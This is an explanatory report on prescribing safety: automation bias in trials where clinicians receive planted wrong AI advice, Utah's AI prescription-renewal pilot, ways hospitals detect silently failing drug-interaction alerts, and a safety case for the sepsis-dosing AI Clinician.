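The pilot covers 190 common medicines for chronic conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. It excludes injections, pain medicines and ADHD drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system may then renew that class by itself. In July 2026, KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that doctors were reviewing every renewal during the initial phase and that the company expected full automation soon.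 In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the pilot, partly because of the risk of drug interactions.

Reviewing 250 renewals will probably reveal a common fault but miss a rare one. If the system wrongly renewed one prescription in 100, the chance that all 250 renewals were correct would be only 8%. If it wrongly renewed one in 1,000, that chance would be 78%, and the system could start working alone before anyone had seen it make that mistake.

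Doctronic told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That figure comes from the company's own review and concerns a different task. Renewing even a familiar medicine can be dangerous if the patient's other medicines have changed, as Ann Midson's had. Doctronic's pilot excludes injections, such as her old blood thinner, but the same thing could happen with tablets if the patient forgot to mention the new drug and it was missing from the pharmacy database.

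## Do clinicians catch wrong treatment advice from an AI tool?

Clinicians catch most advice that is plainly dangerous, but plausible mistakes often mislead them. In a simulated intensive care ward, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe drug doses that an AI system appeared to recommend. In a diagnostic trial, physicians trained to evaluate AI output still scored 14 percentage points lower when some of the AI's recommendations were wrong. No published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians notice when an AI tool leaves out a drug interaction.

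### When the software supplies the plan

An interaction alert appears after a doctor has chosen a medicine, so she can weigh the alert against her reasons for that choice. An AI tool often recommends the medicine, which leaves her with no earlier choice of her own to compare with the advice. Suppose she describes the man with the chest infection and asks what to prescribe, and the tool recommends clarithromycin without mentioning his simvastatin. If she follows the advice, she makes a commission error and an omission error at once.

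Some findings about alerts probably apply to AI tools too. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study seldom opened the right reference page when an alert failed, and a written recommendation could discourage checking in the same way. But an AI tool's answer usually includes some reasoning, which gives the doctor more to examine than a missing alert does, though it may also persuade the doctor to accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it reviews tested this directly.

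### Physicians who had learned to doubt AI

Researchers led by Ihsan Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether training protects physicians from an AI tool's mistakes. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary references. The researchers randomly selected half of the physicians and planted errors in the recommendations they received for three of the six cases.

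In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

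These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points per case on the other three. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the drop was probably larger among physicians who read a flawed recommendation.

Twenty hours of training did not prevent the harm in this trial. The trial can't show whether training reduced it, because every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group working without AI. The 14-point difference is between physicians who saw flawed recommendations and physicians who were helped by correct ones, so it is larger than the difference between seeing a flawed recommendation and working alone.

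### A traffic light beside each answer

In a second trial of diagnosis, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to make physicians more suspicious of an AI tool's wrong answers. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. The other was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic light and based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

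Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives only an overall score for the six cases, so it doesn't show whether the cues also led physicians to reject correct recommendations.

That matters because real tools are not wrong half the time. Let $g$ be the points gained on a case with a flawed recommendation and $l$ the points lost on a case with a sound one. With three cases of each kind, $(g-l)/2 = 7.6$, so $g$ could be 15.2 with no loss on the sound cases, or 20.2 with a loss of 5. For a tool that is wrong in one case out of ten, the average effect of the cues would be

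$$0.1\,g - 0.9\,l.$$

Physicians would gain about 1.5 points overall if they lost nothing on cases where the AI's advice was sound, but they would be about 2.5 points worse off if they lost 5 points on those cases. Green lights could also have encouraged physicians to accept good advice, which would make the cues more helpful than these estimates.

The traffic light warns the doctor only if the other models recognise the mistake. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer advice than one company's models reviewing their own work, which suggests that different companies' models make somewhat different errors. But researchers planted the errors in Qazi's trial, and other models may spot those more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three reviewing models missed a rare interaction, the doctor would see a green light.

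### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

A physician could in principle discover a tool's mistakes by watching what happens to her patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians do this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

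The classification was wrong in both experiments because the drug had the same effect on all patients. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
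| Correct rating of effectiveness (0–100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, compared with 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. Leaving those ten extra patients untreated would mean about five fewer recoveries.

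In the second, physicians concluded that a useless drug worked fairly well. The AI system wasn't necessarily the only cause, because people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians worked without the labels. The gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two kinds of patient does show the system's effect. Because physicians followed the labels, they treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that only six or seven went without the drug, too few for a reliable comparison.

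Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI system may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and weren't told whether the system had been validated. A doctor who knows that two drugs interact is better able to reject bad advice. One who doesn't is in a similar position to these physicians but gets much poorer feedback. She won't see 60 patients on the same pair of drugs in one sitting, and if a patient bleeds a month later, she may blame the illness.

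### AI advice about doses in intensive care

The best evidence on prescribing comes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they have no agreed way to work out the best dose for each patient.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for patients described on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggestion, or that suggestion with an explanation showing which patient data had most influenced it. The AI suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml an hour with it. The shift in vasopressor doses was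 the same with or without the explanation.

Since nobody knows the ideal dose, these shifts could have been improvements or mistakes. But they show that AI advice changes prescriptions even when doctors are sceptical of it. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.16 and less senior ones at 2.55. Attitudes to AI did not predict how closely these doctors followed the suggestions, or how closely the physicians in Vinas's first experiment followed the labels. Asking doctors whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to measure how much they rely on it.

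A later experiment tested whether doctors would stop a dangerous dose. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients and chose doses, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made the recommendation unsafe for two of the patients. The doctors could then change their doses, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

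Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, but that overstates how often they caught the bad advice, because they had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any AI advice. Doctors did not stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations themselves, and for about six of those they did not ask for a colleague's opinion either.

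The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. Some of those stops would reflect legitimate disagreement about the dose, but so many interruptions could make the tool as tiresome as an alert system with a low positive predictive value.

These results are probably close to the best that doctors can do. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the researchers' judgements about which recommendations were safe. The participants knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. Doctors can see an extreme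 dose on the screen, but a recommendation for clarithromycin looks the same whether or not the patient takes simvastatin.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor, so they seem to have recognised the bad doses from what they already knew. Prior knowledge would not have helped them catch a drug interaction they had never heard of.

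### When doctors ignore good advice

Trials without planted errors often find that AI assistance helps. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes one in which 92 physicians decided on treatment and testing in five cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. An earlier trial on diagnosis, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant improvement with GPT-4.

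The scoring of the 2025 treatment trial limits what it can show about safety. Physicians gained points for correct actions but lost none for wrong ones, so a good plan could still score high with a dangerous medicine added. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut GPT-4's benefit to 3.7 points. Graders assessed harm separately, and the share of responses that could cause severe harm was about the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

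Wu and colleagues ran a more recent trial with 101 American physicians and GPT-5.4. Physicians wrote better plans with the model than with conventional resources, but they left out many appropriate recommendations it gave them. If they had included every recommendation the model made, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own answers. Some physicians assigned to use AI never opened it, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it.

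Bad advice can cause this kind of underuse, with a result that resembles alert fatigue. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, clinicians at Penda Health, a group of Kenyan clinics, lost confidence in an AI tool after it gave them unsuitable recommendations, and they then ignored many useful ones.

### What if the AI tool leaves out an interaction?

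The closest experiment on prescriptions is the Chinese study by Liu and colleagues, which also tested two junior pharmacists with and without the model's help. With the model, they caught 61 of the 62 faulty prescriptions, up from 34 without it, and their average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. They also corrected some of the model's mistakes. It wrongly flagged 15 sound prescriptions on its own, but the pharmacists using it wrongly flagged only five.

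This is good evidence that pharmacists can reject false alarms when they can see the model's reasons. It doesn't show whether they can catch errors the model misses, because the model flagged every faulty prescription and none of those prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction. A pharmacist who spends half as long on each prescription may be less likely to notice something the model missed.

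Wu's trial offers some reassurance because physicians recommended appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had left out, so at least some of them did not treat its answer as complete. But the researchers didn't compare how often physicians thought of a particular action after an incomplete answer with how often they did so without AI. The trial therefore doesn't show whether an incomplete answer makes clinicians miss more, as a failed alert did for Lyell's students.

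### Do explanations and citations help?

Explaining an AI tool's advice has done little to protect clinicians when the advice is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of an AI tool for choosing psychiatric medicines in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve, or did worse, after seeing a biased answer, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help.

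Clinicians may miss wrong advice from an AI tool partly because it can come with a convincing explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment with skin images in which explanations may sometimes have done more harm than good.

Citations can also mislead doctors, though they seem more useful because doctors can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease, including questions about treatment. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

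In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and the AI system's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not randomise which answers appeared to have support, so harder questions could explain part of this gap. Even so, a physician can check a citation, find that it seems to agree with the tool, and end up with the wrong answer.

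An AI tool's citation may be accurate but not address the relevant drug interaction. If the tool recommends clarithromycin for a chest infection in a patient who takes simvastatin, a guideline that recommends clarithromycin for chest infections supports the choice of antibiotic, but it may not mention the interaction between the two drugs.

### Does it help to decide before seeing the advice?

Doctors who commit to a plan before seeing the tool's advice have something to compare it with. The doctors in Festor's simulation did this and stopped most of the unsafe doses, but the study had no group that saw the advice first, so their success could have had other causes. Deciding first is not enough by itself, because Goddard's general practitioners did so and still replaced some correct prescriptions with wrong ones.

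Chanda's physicians also answered first. They gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI system was wrong (35%), and switched to the correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right (64%). At those rates, the advice would do more harm than good only if the first kind of case were more than about 1.8 times as common as the second. An AI tool that is right more often than its users can therefore help them overall, even if they catch only about two-thirds of the mistakes that could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

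A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Physicians diagnosed cases more accurately with AI in either order than with conventional resources. This supports either order for diagnosis, but it doesn't show which is safer when the AI's advice is wrong.

Doctors may also need to wait for the tool's answer before telling it their plan. As the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates, what a clinician tells an AI system can make its advice better or worse. If a doctor types that she intends to prescribe clarithromycin, the tool may agree partly because she has stated her plan.

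### Could doctors lose the skill to check?

Clinicians who rely on a tool during a task have not necessarily lost skill, which would mean doing worse without the tool than they did before they started using it. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test clinicians without AI before and after months of regular use. None of the trials described here did so. Qazi's first trial gave physicians 75 minutes, and Festor's doctors took part for about an hour. There appears to be no such study on checking for drug interactions.

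The risk may be greater for new doctors, because a trainee who always has an AI tool may never learn that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin, while a consultant who already knows this may take years to forget it. Vinas's experiments suggest that doctors may also learn something false. After 60 patients, the physicians in the second experiment believed, on average, that the useless drug worked.

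## How can a prescribing system be built so that a missing alert does not reach the patient?

Hospitals can't prevent every missing alert, but they can find faults in days instead of years and add a second check that doesn't depend on the same data. Monitoring has found faults that nobody had reported. No study appears to have measured whether monitoring prevents injuries, and several of the recommended safeguards are based mainly on expert agreement.

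### Starting from the hazard

Safety engineers assume that software will fail and that people will sometimes miss the failure. They first name a hazard, a situation that could injure someone, such as "a clinician orders a dangerous pair of drugs and no alert appears". They list the faults that could cause it and judge how likely and how serious each one is. Then they add controls, collect evidence that the controls work, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

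A hospital can start its list of possible causes with failures at other hospitals, because Wright and colleagues found that similar malfunctions recurred across organisations and record systems. The table gives a worked example of a failure like the one at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where a shared database stored wrong identifiers for medicines.

| Cause | Control to prevent it | Control to detect it | Evidence to keep |
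|---|---|---|---|
| Two prescriptions processed together get the same identifier | Send the drug's name with its identifier, and reject any mismatch | Order an interacting drug for a test patient who has several mail-order prescriptions | Test results after each software change |
| A prescription never reaches the shared database | Resend it until the database confirms receipt | Compare the numbers sent and received each day | Daily count of missing prescriptions |
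| A drug's code changes, but the knowledge base keeps the old one | Search for every rule that uses a code before changing it | List current medicines that match nothing in the knowledge base | The list, with a named person to clear it |
| Wrong records remain after a repair | Resend the correct data | Compare a sample of stored records with the originals | Error rate in the sample |

A team would think of the test in the first row only if it had asked how two prescriptions could get mixed up. Comparing stored records with the originals requires less foresight, because it reveals wrong identifiers whatever caused them.

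Early detection matters because more patients go unprotected each day a fault continues. Staff discovered the VA's fault 888 days after it began. If a similar fault blocked the alert for one dangerous order a day, 888 of those orders would go through in that time. A weekly test that detected the fault would limit the number to about seven.

### England's standards and the American guides

Two standards apply this method to health software in England. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their products, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Hospitals and general practices must assess the risks of the system as they will use it. That assessment should cover decisions such as not turning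 on the duplicate check that could have protected Paula Hughes.

According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, suppliers must submit a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report for a full assessment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NHS England's clinical safety group authorises release only after reviewing and signing off these documents.

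The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which broadly means considering them and having a good reason for any departure. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 created a stronger duty to comply, which can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England still applies the weaker duty to the current versions and expects future versions to come under the new powers.

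Those revisions are under way. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and NHS England plans to publish its response with a proposed approach. Eleven focus groups reviewed the standards in 2025. All wanted risk management to remain mandatory, but participants considered enforcement too weak and found gaps in how the standards deal with AI, monitoring after launch and interactions between complex systems. The last gap is relevant to the VA's fault, which arose in the connection between two record systems.

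DCB0129 and DCB0160 tell organisations how to manage risk but don't specify which alerts their software must have, so they don't fill the gap in national design standards that HSSIB found.

Healthcare organisations in the United States can assess their own electronic records with a set of checklists called the SAFER Guides. The guide on ordering, ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), recommends that hospitals monitor how well their alerts work, test them after changes and analyse overrides. It also recommends rechecking all of a patient's active medicines when somebody records a new allergy. A similar recheck for newly recorded medicines would help in cases like Jean Crocker's, where the enoxaparin order may have come before the pharmacist's note about warfarin.

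Hospitals grade themselves on each recommendation, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". The grade measures what staff do, not whether they have found every fault, so a hospital can honestly give itself the top grade for monitoring while one of its alerts is broken.

### Test orders after every update

The most direct way to test an alert is to order the dangerous combination. A tester creates a fictional patient who takes simvastatin, then orders clarithromycin and records whether the alert appears. ONC recommends using test patients in the live system and repeating the tests after any change to decision support or any major software upgrade. The repeat tests should cover old alerts as well as new ones, because an update can break something that nobody meant to change.

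One test order is enough to show that the whole interaction check is down, but faults that hide only some alerts require more. If a fault hides a share $q$ of alerts and the tester picks $n$ drug pairs at random, the probability of finding the fault is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Share of alerts hidden | Test orders for a 95% chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

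Few hospitals could spare someone to enter 299 orders by hand after every update, but a computer script could enter them overnight. Choosing the tests carefully also reduces how many are needed. The set should include at least one medicine for each way that medicines get into the record, such as a hospital order, a mail-order prescription and a list from another clinic. Testers should also use an ordinary clinician's account, because some systems let each user filter the warnings, as Ann Midson's general practice software did.

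ONC also recommends taking the Leapfrog Group's simulated-patient test every year. The test helps find gaps in a hospital's settings, but a fault that begins the day after it could last nearly a year before the next test.

### Counting alerts

Test orders find only the faults somebody thought to test for, but counting how often alerts appear can reveal others. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of counts for 226 alerts at a hospital in Portland, Oregon. An expert looked at a graph for each alert and picked out 21 suspicious patterns. The team confirmed four malfunctions, found harmless explanations for eight patterns, and could not explain the other nine. Neither the hospital's analysts nor its users had noticed any of the four.

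The researchers then tried a cheaper method, the control chart, which factories use to spot faults in production. If an alert appears an average of $\bar c$ times a month, random variation should normally keep its monthly count between

$$\bar c - 3\sqrt{\bar c} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar c + 3\sqrt{\bar c}.$$

An alert that fires 100 times a month on average should therefore stay between 70 and 130, and a month with 50 would need investigating. Other rules catch smaller changes that last longer, for example by flagging eight monthly counts in a row below the average.

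Control charts could be used for 154 of the 226 alerts, since the rest had no stable history to compare with. They flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns among those alerts, which gives the paper's sensitivity of 95%. But that figure measures agreement with the expert's judgment, and many of the suspicious patterns were harmless. The charts flagged 62 alerts in all, and even if all nine unexplained patterns were malfunctions, no more than 13 of the 62 (21%) would have been real faults. With so many false alarms, the people who monitor alerts can also get alert fatigue.

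Kassakian and colleagues left out interaction alerts because the hospital got its interaction check from an outside supplier. These alerts are also harder to monitor with this method because many drug pairs trigger an alert only a few times a month. If a pair averages nine alerts a month, the lower limit is zero, so a month with no alerts stays within the limits. If the hospital instead counts all interaction alerts together and usually sees 3,000 a month, the lower limit is about 2,836, and a fault that hides 3% of them could easily go unnoticed. Hospitals would do better to count them in groups, for example by the source of the patient's other medicines.

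More elaborate statistical methods can detect some faults. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six models on four alerts from Brigham and Women's Hospital that they knew had malfunctioned. Some models look for changes in the usual alert count, while others predict the next count from earlier ones and flag large errors. Five of the six detected the faults in alerts for lead tests and pneumonia vaccines. The sixth detected the fault in the thyroid-test alert for patients on amiodarone.

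That last alert had fired less and less often instead of stopping suddenly. A model that keeps adjusting to recent counts can treat a slow decline as normal variation, so a hospital may need more than one kind of model. Because Ray and colleagues studied only alerts with known faults, their results don't show how many false alarms the models would raise among hundreds of working alerts.

All these methods detect changes, so they miss faults that were present from the start. Each of the VA's new sites had sent wrong identifiers since its first day, and more than half of the malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected had existed since the alert's launch. To find such faults, a hospital can compare alerts with prescriptions. For example, every patient who received both clarithromycin and simvastatin should have triggered an alert. If the pharmacy supplied that pair to 40 patients last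 month and only six of them triggered an alert, the check has failed or somebody has turned it off. The comparison works only if the pharmacy's records don't pass through the same faulty connection.

### What Mayo Clinic's screening method can find

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, reviewed about 1,500 pop-up alerts from the first half of 2023 using reporting tools already in the hospital's record system. The team ranked the alerts by how often clinicians overrode them and looked for points where the frequency doubled or halved. They then showed graphs of the data to an existing panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff, who discussed why each alert existed and why people dismissed it.

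Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been a steady nuisance, and three had risen sharply. One of the three warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. It surged in April 2023, around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic. The alert had become a problem because hospital policy changed and because it interrupted bedside nurses, who considered the task outside their role.

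This method is good at finding alerts that annoy people, but it is poorly suited to finding missing ones. Al Wahsh and colleagues counted only alerts that clinicians had overridden, and an alert that never appears cannot be overridden. They also excluded drug interactions. A hospital could still use a panel like theirs, which reviewed the most troublesome alerts in a single session, and show it the alerts whose numbers had fallen most as well as those whose numbers had risen.

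### Reading what clinicians type

Many systems let clinicians type a reason when they override an alert, and some of these comments are complaints that the alert is wrong. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) examined whether override comments could expose malfunctions by classifying the alerts at their organisation that had at least ten comments. They found malfunctions in 26% of all the organisation's active alerts. They also tried faster ways to review the comments. One is to search for words that irritated people use, which they recommend to hospitals with few resources.

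Clinicians can report a false alert in a comment, but comments uncover missing alerts only by luck. A comment such as "patient not on this medicine" is worth investigating even if the false alert did no harm, because a wrong drug identifier may also be preventing alerts for real interactions. But some clinicians will give a routine reason instead, as the VA nurse practitioner did.

Reviewing patients' records can find missing alerts more reliably, because the reviewer can start with patients who should have had one. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions that a team found while testing one alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The team worked out what had gone wrong mainly from clinicians' feedback and reviews of past records. Few hospitals could give that much attention to every alert.

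### Showing what the software checked

Even good monitoring takes time to detect a fault, so the prescriber needs protection in the meantime. The simplest would be a message when the interaction check is incomplete. If a patient takes eight medicines and one has no code, the screen could read: "Checked against 7 of 8 medicines. Not checked: St John's wort." The doctor would then need to look up one pair instead of eight.

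Lyell and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports telling clinicians about specific gaps in the software's checks. Students opened the right reference page about three times as often when they knew the software checked nothing as when an alert failed to appear. A message about a gap might prompt the same care. But clinicians would probably learn to ignore a message that appeared on every order, so it should appear only when a check is missing.

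Such a message could also give false reassurance. At the VA, software that counted the medicines it had checked could have reported a complete check while comparing the new drug with the wrong ones. A safer design would display the name of each drug used in the check, based on the identifier the software received. A doctor who ordered clarithromycin for a man on simvastatin and folic acid might then see "checked against folic acid, folic acid" and notice that simvastatin was missing. A list of names would take up more of the screen, and a busy doctor might not read it.

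Verification also has to be quick. ONC recommends giving users access to drug references directly from the record, but the students already had this and rarely used it when an alert failed. At half a minute per pair, checking a new drug against each of a patient's 15 medicines would take more than seven minutes. A tool that accepted the whole list at once would make checking more realistic, as long as it didn't use the same knowledge base as the alerts. Otherwise it would repeat their errors and make doctors more certain that no interaction existed.

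### Why a second checker must be independent

Hospitals often rely on a second person, usually a pharmacist, to catch what the prescriber misses. This helps less if both tend to miss the same things.

If two people check every order without using alerts, each misses 20% of dangerous orders, and their mistakes are independent, then both miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of those orders.

Now suppose that both rely on the same alert. When it works, each misses only 5%. In the 10% of cases when it is silent, each misses 80%. Each person's overall miss rate is then

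$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 12.5\%,$$

which is much better than 20%. But the share of dangerous orders that both miss is

$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.80^2 \approx 6.6\%.$$

With alerts, each person catches more dangerous orders, but the pair lets more of them through than two people working without alerts. Each person misses 12.5% of these orders, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.6%. The true rate is roughly four times that, and 97% of the joint misses happen when no alert appears.

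Adding more people who rely on the same alert provides little extra protection. With five of them, about 3.3% of dangerous orders would still get through, compared with 0.003% if their mistakes were independent. Changing how the second person works helps far more.

| First checker | Second checker | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the alert (misses 12.5%) | Relies on the same alert (misses 12.5%) | 6.6% |
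| Works without the alert (misses 20%) | Works without the alert (misses 20%) | 4.0% |
| Relies on the alert (misses 12.5%) | Works without the alert (misses 20%) | 2.5% |

The best combination is one checker who uses the alert and one who doesn't, even though the one without it is less accurate. These numbers are invented. Real checkers are never fully independent, because an interaction that few people know about is hard for everyone to catch, and a doctor who expects a pharmacist to check the order may take less care.

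A pharmacist who reads the same medication list and sees the same alerts as the doctor provides less protection than a hospital might expect. A community pharmacy that uses a different knowledge base is a more independent check, but only if it knows all the patient's medicines. The patient is another independent source, and asking what they take could have revealed the over-the-counter paracetamol missing from Hughes's history.

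Software can also act as the second checker. A hospital could run all its current prescriptions through a second company's knowledge base every night and send any serious differences between the two knowledge bases' results to a pharmacist. This would catch an interacting pair missing from the first knowledge base, but not a medicine missing from the list that both programs use.

### Which controls have evidence from patients or orders?

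The controls with the best evidence are those that make alerts more effective when they appear.

| Control | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Blocking a specific dangerous order | Fewer such orders, in a randomised trial and in one hospital's records |
| Alerts tailored to intensive care | Fewer high-risk combinations given to patients, in a randomised trial |
| Yearly simulated-patient test | Fewer injuries at hospitals with higher scores, possibly for other reasons |
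| Counting alerts and reading comments | Discovery of real faults, with no measure of harm to patients |
| Test orders after every update | Expert agreement, and known faults that such tests could have caught |
| Showing what the software checked | Indirect support from the experiment with students |
| Independent second checker | The arithmetic above, which depends on invented miss rates |

The first two do little about silent failures. A hard stop uses the same codes and medication lists as an ordinary alert, so a wrong drug identifier can disable both.

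ONC drew on published research and expert consensus for the SAFER Guides. It labels its recommendation to monitor alerts "strong", but much of the research it cites in support shows that malfunctions occur and how to find them, not that finding them prevents injuries. It cites a general review of AI in pharmacy to support yearly testing of AI used in medication ordering. The lack of outcome evidence is understandable, because a trial would need a great many hospitals to detect a reduction in injuries. Kassakian and colleagues estimate from their four confirmed malfunctions that a site with more than 200 alerts will find only one or two a year, and few of those will injure anyone.

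### A safety case for the AI Clinician

AI tools that recommend treatment need the same analysis, but a wrong answer is harder to define. The most detailed published example concerns the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Doctors in one of the experiments on AI advice saw its suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues report that it learned from the records of 17,083 patients. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and recommends a dose of each treatment.

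The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose the actions that lead to the highest total reward. Its developers gave it a positive reward if a patient was alive after 90 days and a negative one if the patient had died. That reward doesn't directly discourage a dangerous dose if the patient survives.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS, a method that connects the hazards of a whole system to safety requirements for its machine-learning part. They defined four hazardous decisions with help from clinical experts, then counted how often real clinicians had made each one.

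| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 times (3%) |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 times (54%) |
| Adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 times (37%) |

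The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than the clinicians in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. To improve it, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward for every hazardous decision in the training data:

$$r' = r - 30h,$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $h$ is 1 for a hazardous decision and 0 otherwise. They then trained the system again. Clinicians had made a hazardous decision in 21,489 of 984,269 blocks of time (2.2%). The original system recommended one in 20,079 and the retrained system in 18,929 (1.9%), or 12% fewer than the clinicians.

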